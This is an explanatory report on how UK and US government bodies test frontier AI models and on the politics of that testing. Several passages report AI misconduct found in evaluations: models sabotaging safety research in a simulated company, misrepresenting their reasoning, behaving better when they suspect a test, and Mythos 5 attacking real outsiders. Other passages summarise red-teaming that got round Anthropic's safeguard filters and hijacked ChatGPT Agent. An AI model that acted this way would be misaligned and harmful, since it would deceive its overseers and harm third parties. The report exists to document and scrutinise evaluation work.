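Besides measuring a model's capabilities with hacking exercises, AISI tests whether the model misbehaves when given the opportunity. Evaluation awareness causes the most trouble in these tests.

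In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and has the chance to sabotage safety research. They chose this setting because a model that behaved badly there could undermine efforts to make later models safe. They tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and also examined whether the models could distinguish a test from real use.

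AISI has tried to make such simulations more convincing. It adapted Petri, a testing framework published by Anthropic, and reports that its version substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. It then summarised tasks from records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran them through the simulation. If a model was suspicious of one of these real tasks, the testers could ask whether the cause was the task itself or something about the simulation.

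In 2026 AISI applied tests of this kind to newer Claude models. Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6 and was significantly more likely to produce outputs that misrepresented its written reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. The limits AISI gave for these results included the small number of scenarios and evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness matters most for Opus 4.7, which might have behaved well because it suspected a test.

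By the end of the year this problem had grown. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it, that some are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in one pre-deployment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals.

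A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and it may behave the same either way. If suspicion makes no difference, 300 runs without misbehaviour put a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the model's true rate of misbehaviour. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves once it has thought of a test. If it has that thought in 96% of runs, only 12 of the 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Those 12 clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 22%, and the testers would need about 7,500 runs in total to bring the limit back down to 1%.

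| | Suspicion makes no difference | Suspicion always prevents misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Informative runs out of 300 | 300 | 12 |
| Highest plausible rate of misbehaviour after a clean result | 1% | 22% |
| Runs needed for a limit of 1% | 300 | 7,500 |

The truth for Mythos 5.2 probably lies between these two columns, but outsiders do not know where. In Anthropic's own measurements, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each test transcript. The judge connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.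 The objection is a good one, because the earlier experiment with OpenAI's o3 showed that such an estimate is possible.

A model's awareness of being tested does not weaken bad results in the same way. After models in AISI's own cyber tests acted against real outsiders in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the test to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

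A developer therefore cannot dismiss a bad result on the grounds that the model thought it was being tested, but testers have reason to discount a good one. This makes AISI more useful for finding problems than for giving reassurance. It also gives AISI a practical reason not to certify models as safe, besides the science being new.

### Who learns the results

AISI aims to report to the developer before release, so that the company can strengthen its safeguards and consider the findings when deciding about release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the findings also inform AISI's regular work with national security bodies and foreign counterparts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, works with AISI on threats from new models. A benefit of having a government tester is that even if a company releases a model that AISI thinks dangerous,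 the people who defend British networks can know what to expect.

The public learns less. AISI has published detailed results for some named models, including Mythos Preview. But its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, combined two years of testing to describe general trends. Such a report can show how quickly models are improving at biology or hacking, but it is much less helpful for finding out whether a company released a particular model against AISI's advice.

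AISI needs each company's goodwill for the next test, so publishing criticism could put its access at risk. The published findings do not suggest that it has gone easy on the developers. AISI reported the sabotage by Mythos Preview and its own quick defeat of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the public cannot judge whether it has left out anything worse, either to protect security or to stay on good terms with a company.

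### Whether to put testing into law

In its report of 18 November 2026, the Commons committee praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but considered voluntary cooperation an inadequate basis for it. It said cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about safety. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 two months earlier had illustrated the lack of guaranteed access before release.

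The committee also identified a lack of legal powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims independently, and restrict or halt deployment, as well as too few controls on internal deployment. In the committee's view, the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision. Developers now largely make that choice when they set their own thresholds.

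The government's position shifted during the year but did not settle. In December 2025 it favoured leaving existing regulators to deal with AI in the settings where people use it, and argued against "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". This can work for an AI product in a hospital or a bank, which already has a regulator, but it is less suited to a general-purpose model before release, when nobody has yet put it to a particular use. By October 2026, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government wanted to lead on regulation but struggled to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

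Narayan gave the government's case a few days later, in the 12 October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not look to law alone. The minister recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when the state created a small inspectorate able to enforce them. This is a fair argument for building expertise, which AISI has plenty of, but unlike the factory inspectors, AISI has no laws to enforce.

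Pressure for legislation also came from inside the state. In the speech where she stated AISI's budget, Metreweli called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She wanted this evaluation to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. Her proposals also covered open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

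The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing the next day. He told the BBC that a British law could achieve only so much because frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it acted alone. He argued that the technology would be needed to deal with the risks that concerned people. Business Quarter notes that British organisations increasingly rent advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so a rule that led a few foreign companies to withhold their models could affect many industries.

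Reynolds's argument is strongest against a law intended to slow AI development, which Britain could hardly impose on companies in California or Hangzhou. Requiring companies to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain would burden them much less, and some would probably comply to keep their British customers. The lack of a testing law has not guaranteed access to models either. US export restrictions cut foreign users off from Mythos 5 in June, and Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to US organisations.

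The same episode also shows how little such a law might achieve. If the duty applied only to models on sale in Britain, Anthropic could still have released Mythos 5.1 to its American partners without showing it to AISI, as it did. Legal powers could also make companies less open with AISI, since they may share less with an inspector than with a partner. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered tools and information that a statute might not have covered. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

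For now the government is seeking an international agreement instead. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and that Britain could introduce its own protections before the negotiations end.

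## The US testing centre and its agreements with five companies

Most of the developers whose models Britain wants to test are American, and the United States has its own testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Like AISI, it tests an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. It has far less money than AISI, and the government has renamed it twice.

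### Two new names and one new mission

The Biden administration set up the centre as the US AI Safety Institute after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute's strategic vision, which NIST released in May 2024, had two core principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. The institute's job was to develop tests and guidelines, which officials argued would speed up innovation.

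In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre's new mission was to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, to make voluntary agreements with developers, and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and help protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

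The practical change was smaller than Lutnick's language suggests. The institute was already doing a good deal of national security work under Biden, and its agreements with developers continued under Trump. But the word "demonstrable" may matter, because testers can demonstrate that a model is able to break into a computer network much more easily than they can demonstrate that it would sabotage its developer's safety research if it had the chance, which AISI tries to find out. The American mission statement does not mention such work, but it does not rule it out, since it gives its three risks only as examples.

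On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI became CAISSI, its second renaming, but almost nothing else changed. The mission on the centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly word for word the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI".

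Neither change required a vote in Congress. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) notes that the centre lacks permanent legal standing. An administration can therefore change its priorities or leaders fairly easily, and a later one can reverse those changes just as easily.

### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding provided for the institute to have access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety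 Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before and after release, and joint research. By then the centre had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said those partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

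SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier laboratory now took part. That overstates it a little, because none of these announcements named Meta.

NIST says developers frequently provide the centre with versions of their models that have reduced or removed safeguards. It does not say which companies do so or for which tests.

The announcements also do not define a major model, set a minimum testing period or mention any power to delay a release. A company could presumably hand over a model a few days before launch, receive a worrying report and release the model anyway without breaking any term NIST has described. The full agreements may be stricter, but the public has little information about them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website on the three new agreements.

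Companies that take part get free help from government specialists and can show customers and politicians that they are behaving responsibly. Ronald Lewis, of the security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that participation also increases demand for security products. Fear of stricter measures may also have influenced the companies whose agreements NIST announced in May. The day before the announcement, The New York Times had reported that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. The companies must have been negotiating before that report appeared, but they may well have known what the administration was considering.

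### TRAINS and classified testing

In November 2024 the centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brings in specialists from other parts of government to help with testing. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* adds that by May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies.

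The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological risks, chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members develop new tests, assess risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises. They regularly give the centre feedback and may also take part in its evaluations of particular models.

Such an arrangement is especially useful for assessing weapons risks. Judging whether a model's detailed answer about nuclear weapon design is dangerous requires knowing whether it is correct, and most of the people who know work in the national laboratories and are not allowed to discuss it outside them. Government specialists can, at least in principle, assess the real answer instead of relying on a harmless substitute.

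The 2025 mission put the centre in charge of unclassified evaluations. The agreements of May 2026 also support testing in classified environments, though NIST does not say which tests take place there or which agency runs them. In classified work, testers can ask questions that should not be published, but the public, and perhaps many of the developer's own staff, cannot check how the testers reached their conclusions.

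### The security work of 2025

The best public evidence of what the centre can do comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which in September 2025 each described weaknesses that government testers had found in their products.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre's team found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer for its user. In certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using for a session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

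At first the testers thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block an attack. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. They used ChatGPT Agent to help find the attack. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of learning about it.

The centre did well to find these flaws, which a tester looking only at the software might have dismissed and one looking only at the model would probably have missed. But this is not a clear success for assessment before release. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped the team understand how the system worked, but the team carried out its red-teaming on the released product. By OpenAI's account, it found the flaws during this continuing work. If so, the product was already available to customers when the testers discovered that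 an attacker could take it over.

The work with Anthropic began earlier in the process. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its "constitutional classifiers", filters designed to catch attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The American and British testers examined several versions of the filters, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before Anthropic released them. Anthropic gave the testers considerably more access than an ordinary user has.

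| What Anthropic provided | How it helped the testers |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of the filters | They could find weaknesses before the filters went into use |
| Versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected | They could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones |
| Internal documents on the filters' design and known weaknesses | They could concentrate on the most promising places to look |
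| The scores that the filters gave to each attempt | They could tell whether a failed attack had come close |

With this help, the testers found ways to mislead the filters with false information in the input and to disguise harmful requests so the filters missed them. They also built an automated system that turned a weak attack into an effective one. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one attack exposed a more general fault, so the company redesigned the structure of its safeguards. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using the automated system's results to make improvements.

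It is hard to say how much of this the American centre did. Anthropic credits both governments' testers without saying who found what. OpenAI says the American team found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, while AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The centre's account, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is three short paragraphs that refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

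Both companies chose what to publish, and both described testers finding problems and engineers fixing them. Neither post mentions a disagreement with the testers or a recommendation that the company rejected, though there may have been none. The posts do include details that a marketing department would probably have preferred to leave out, such as the success rate of the attack on ChatGPT Agent, and they are specific enough to show that the testing led to real changes.

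Both companies also concluded that ongoing work is more useful than a single evaluation. OpenAI wrote that ongoing work could go deeper than one-off tests before release, and Anthropic wrote that testers needed time to learn a system well enough to find complicated faults. The evidence here supports them, since a tester with a week's access would have had little time to return to two apparently harmless flaws. A company might also prefer ongoing work partly because nobody has to pass or fail.

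### Forty evaluations on ten million dollars

By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that had not yet been released. NIST does not say how many evaluations took place before release or how thorough they were.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The gap is slightly wider if AISI's budget is £80 million, the figure Metreweli gave in December. At two evaluations a month, the centre's entire budget would provide a little over $400,000 for each, but the centre also has to write standards, study foreign models and coordinate other agencies.

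The $10 million used in the comparison with Britain probably understates what the US government spends on testing models, because when a scientist at a national laboratory helps with a test, the laboratory may pay for much of the work. However, the centre cannot count on these borrowed specialists as much as on its own staff, because they have other jobs. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, although this would better equip the centre to test OpenAI's own models.

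Leadership has been another weakness. In April 2026 the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Burns had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job, but four days later no longer held the post. SecureWorld reports that White House officials had objected to Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision a federal judge later called "Orwellian", after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

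There are good reasons to worry when a company's former employee takes charge of testing its products, although people who understand frontier models well enough to run such a centre have often worked for a developer. Giving up the shares also ended the most obvious conflict of interest. The removal is more troubling if the dispute was the real reason, because staff who have to assess Anthropic's next model may conclude that their superiors care which company looks good. The testing relationship seems to have survived, since Anthropic's agreement was still in force in May.

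Chris Fall replaced Burns and announced the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but left within a few months. The Associated Press reports that Fall resigned, while a congressional letter from August cites public reporting that the White House forced Fall out. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also running the centre.

### The halt in publication

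The centre had published some of its findings in earlier years, including the joint reports with AISI in 2024 and a later evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This largely stopped in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out an executive order on the security of advanced AI, which Trump had signed on 2 June.

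The halt may not have been total. NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so at least one assessment appeared around the time of the instruction or later. But in November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

A pause could be reasonable. A new order may change which agency is responsible for a test, and officials may want to decide what is safe to disclose before they publish more. Some findings should stay secret, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker. The centre can still give such findings to the developer and other agencies. These reasons do not explain why a pause would have to last five months or cover research on testing methods.

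Publication also gives companies a stronger reason to fix problems. The Associated Press compares the centre with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Car buyers can use those results to choose a safer car, so a manufacturer with a poor score has a reason to improve. A company that receives a poor report from the centre in private has less to lose by ignoring it. Without publication, outsiders also cannot tell whether the centre is doing good work.

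Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote about the reported instruction to two White House officials, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (Budd, 2026). In the version of the letter released by his office, Budd asks them to allow publication where possible and argues that the centre's research helps American companies that build models and design tests (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

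On 13 August Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, sent the Commerce Department a list of questions to answer by 1 September. Khanna (2026) asked specifically why both directors had been removed, why documents about the testing agreements had disappeared, and why reports had been blocked. Khanna was particularly concerned about China, and argued that the centre was making a dangerous situation worse by refusing to publish what it knew about content manipulation by Chinese AI. Budd and Khanna gave different reasons, but both thought secrecy at the centre was harming American interests, which its 2025 mission was to promote.

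### Moving closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays this from The Information, a technology news site. A White House official told the site that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the change necessary. According to a senior Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job, to help manage the centre. If that is right, the White House was helping to run the centre well before October.

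By 8 November, two former government officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that politics will now influence judgements about hacking and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. The informality of the arrangement adds to the concern, because Congress could at least read and object to a formal rule that let the White House edit reports.

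Others think the centre could gain from being closer to the president, because it might become more prominent and perhaps get more money. This is a serious argument, because an independent tester is not much use if nobody acts on its findings. Transformer argues that the American system for vetting models has had little influence over outcomes. If CAISI's staff found that a new model could attack the power grid, they might be able to warn the right people much faster through a direct line to the national cyber director than by sending a report through the Commerce Department.

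The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and had commissioned a council of scientific advisers to report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". The administration's only explanation for the move is therefore the one about coordination, from an unnamed official.

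So far the evidence for a loss of independence is stronger than the evidence for a gain in influence. The White House had already intervened over a director, and the administration had restricted what the centre could publish. The centre's budget was still $10 million in November. However, none of the reports shows that an official changed a finding, and a larger budget or a faster response to a dangerous model could still come. AISI is also part of a government, so answering to politicians does not by itself make a tester unreliable. But AISI publishes detailed results on named models, which gives outsiders some chance of noticing if its conclusions start to follow its government's wishes. With CAISI, they would have to rely on leaks or on the companies it tests.

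## The June 2026 US executive order and its unpublished testing framework

The testing centre stopped publishing after President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) created a second way for the US government to examine a model before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, has the leading role. The order does not mention the testing centre, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the head of NIST. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models.

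### From Mythos to a shelved draft

The administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office and resisted most proposals that might slow the industry. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the change of course to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help, in particular Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Attackers and defenders can both use this ability, so it matters who gets it first. R&D World describes the danger that prompted the order as an adversary attacking the software of power grids, banks and hospitals faster than anyone could repair it.

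By early May officials were considering several responses. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), one plan would have required the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The order Trump eventually signed is close to this second approach.

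Schwartz and Palazzolo, in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*, describe a briefing for OpenAI, Anthropic, the smaller developer Reflection AI and others shortly before the planned signing on 21 May. The White House had invited top AI executives to the ceremony, but Trump called it off. BGR, a lobbying firm, writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that he did so only hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. In *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, binarybreakaway (2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

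Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version in private. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two texts nearly identical. One important difference is that the final order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the draft, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

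Thirty days contain 20 to 22 working days, about the minimum that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most outside evaluations. On the schedule Britain's AISI described, this would be enough for automated tests and some manual work, but probably not for the deepest tier of testing. However, 30 days is the maximum under the American order, so a company could offer only a week.

### What the order provides

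Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things with other agencies. One was a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.

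Whether a model is covered therefore depends on how well it performs in hacking tests, not on its size or the computing power used to train it. This is sensible, since a small model with specialised training could be good at hacking. But a developer cannot tell from public information whether its next model will be covered.

The other was a voluntary framework through which a developer can do three things:

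1. It can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. It can work with the government to select the "trusted partners" that will have early access.

The order does not list the partners, set criteria for them or explain what happens if the company and the government disagree. The stated purpose of early access is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse, which companies may choose to join, is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.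 These provisions look more like a plan to give defenders a head start than a test that a model must pass.

The section ends with a clause that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

### What the 30 days precede

Under the order, the government has access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners". Public release comes later, and the order does not specify how much later. Many accounts describe the 30 days as a period before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* summarises the order as asking for previews of models before companies release them to the public, and Taft describes it in much the same way. These summaries are accurate but omit the release to trusted partners.

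Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 22 October. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 1 September, 30 days before the partners' and 51 days before the public's. If the 30 days were instead counted back from public release, the government's access would begin on 22 September, nine days before the partners'. Under that rule, if the partner stage lasted more than 30 days, the partners would have Heron before the government did.

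The difference matters most for models such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations without a general release. A review of such a model might never have begun if it were tied to public release. The order's wording covers that case, but it is unclear how it would apply to a developer that releases a model publicly without first sharing it with partners.

### A framework that only participants can read

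The 60 days ran out on 1 August. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration was negotiating with companies by early July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete. The administration did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

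The next day officials briefed a wider group of companies on the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. The group also included the chip maker Nvidia and Meta, which had not been part of any of the testing centre's announced agreements. Uninvited companies received no official information, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would receive the details.

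Most of what is publicly known about the contents comes from unnamed people familiar with these meetings, chiefly the sources for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The table compares their account with the order.

| | Order of 2 June | Framework, as described by Axios' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
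| Open models | No mention | Excluded |
| Who reviews | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Version of the model | Developers may ask about models under development | As close to public release as possible |
| Security | Rules to follow in the framework | High-security storage and detailed access logs |
| Trusted partners | Company and government select them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

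The exclusion of open models is hard to defend on security grounds, because users who have downloaded such a model can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. Although a voluntary American framework could not reach Chinese developers, it could have covered American developers of open models. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

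The Daily Signal also relayed two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the framework would change as the technology developed. National security is a good reason to hide the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worried the government. It is a much weaker reason to hide the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Expected changes to the framework need not prevent its publication, since governments routinely publish rules and then revise them.

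Secrecy may also favour the largest companies. Three of them commented on the draft, while a smaller rival might not know whether the framework would cover its next model or what protection its trade secrets would receive. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so the harm to small developers may be limited at first, but it would grow as their models improved.

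Both supporters and opponents of regulation criticised the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished. It is unclear whether the White House had published it by December.

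### Which releases went through it

The best candidate is Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced the model on 30 September and at first released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Google was also voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. Google released the model generally on 13 October, the date of Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

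This resembles the order's sequence of government, trusted partners and public. But AFP does not report that Google used the August framework, that the NSA had designated Argon a covered frontier model, or that the government helped choose the experts. It is also unclear when the government's access began, because Google described it in the present tense on the day it announced the partner release. If that access had only just begun, the government received the model alongside the partners, and at most 13 days before the public. If it began in early September, the release followed the order exactly.

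Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 may also have been vetted under the framework. Only US organisations vetted it before its release in September, and it is not publicly known whether they did so under the framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 too early for this, before officials had finished the document.

So little is disclosed that nobody outside the process can count the reviews or judge them. The companies may say they gave the government early access, which is good publicity, without revealing how long officials had the model or what they found.

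### What the arrangement leaves out

The order's benchmarking process covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not become a covered frontier model under the order. The framework's reference to "national security risks" could be broader, but without a definition it is hard to tell. The testing centre still examines biological and chemical dangers under its separate agreements, on a small budget. Neither the order nor the leaked account mentions tests of whether a model would deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. A similar criticism on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, is that the framework does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

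A developer can also use a covered model internally for months without giving the government access, because the 30-day period depends on a planned release to partners. The developer may ask earlier whether the model is covered, but does not have to. This gap is serious because a model can do damage before release, including during testing, as some did that summer. Axios' sources said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not specify whose employees. This limit would narrow the gap if it applied to the developer's own staff, since it would restrict internal use for up to 30 days, but if it applied to officials, it would only be a precaution against leaks.

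The order does not require anyone to publish results. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order also specifies no consequence for a bad result. Suppose the NSA found that Heron could disable a regional power grid. Under the order, officials could usefully tell the developer, warn the grid's operators and help them repair the flaws, but they could not delay the release. To delay or stop it, they would need the developer's agreement or some other legal power.

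### Whether a company could refuse

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications". Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime".

The order itself sets no penalty for refusing, and its clause on licensing gives companies limited protection. The clause prevents officials from reading a licensing power into section 3, but a later section preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

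Before the framework existed, officials had shown that they could affect releases in other ways. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. About ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed controls that effectively banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, according to Noqta, a technology site summarising other press reports. The department lifted the controls on 1 July, reportedly on condition that Anthropic's filters block more than 99% of attempts to break its usage policy. Noqta also reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick personally approved about 20 initial partners. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called this pattern of case-by-case intervention without clear rules a "shadow AI policy".

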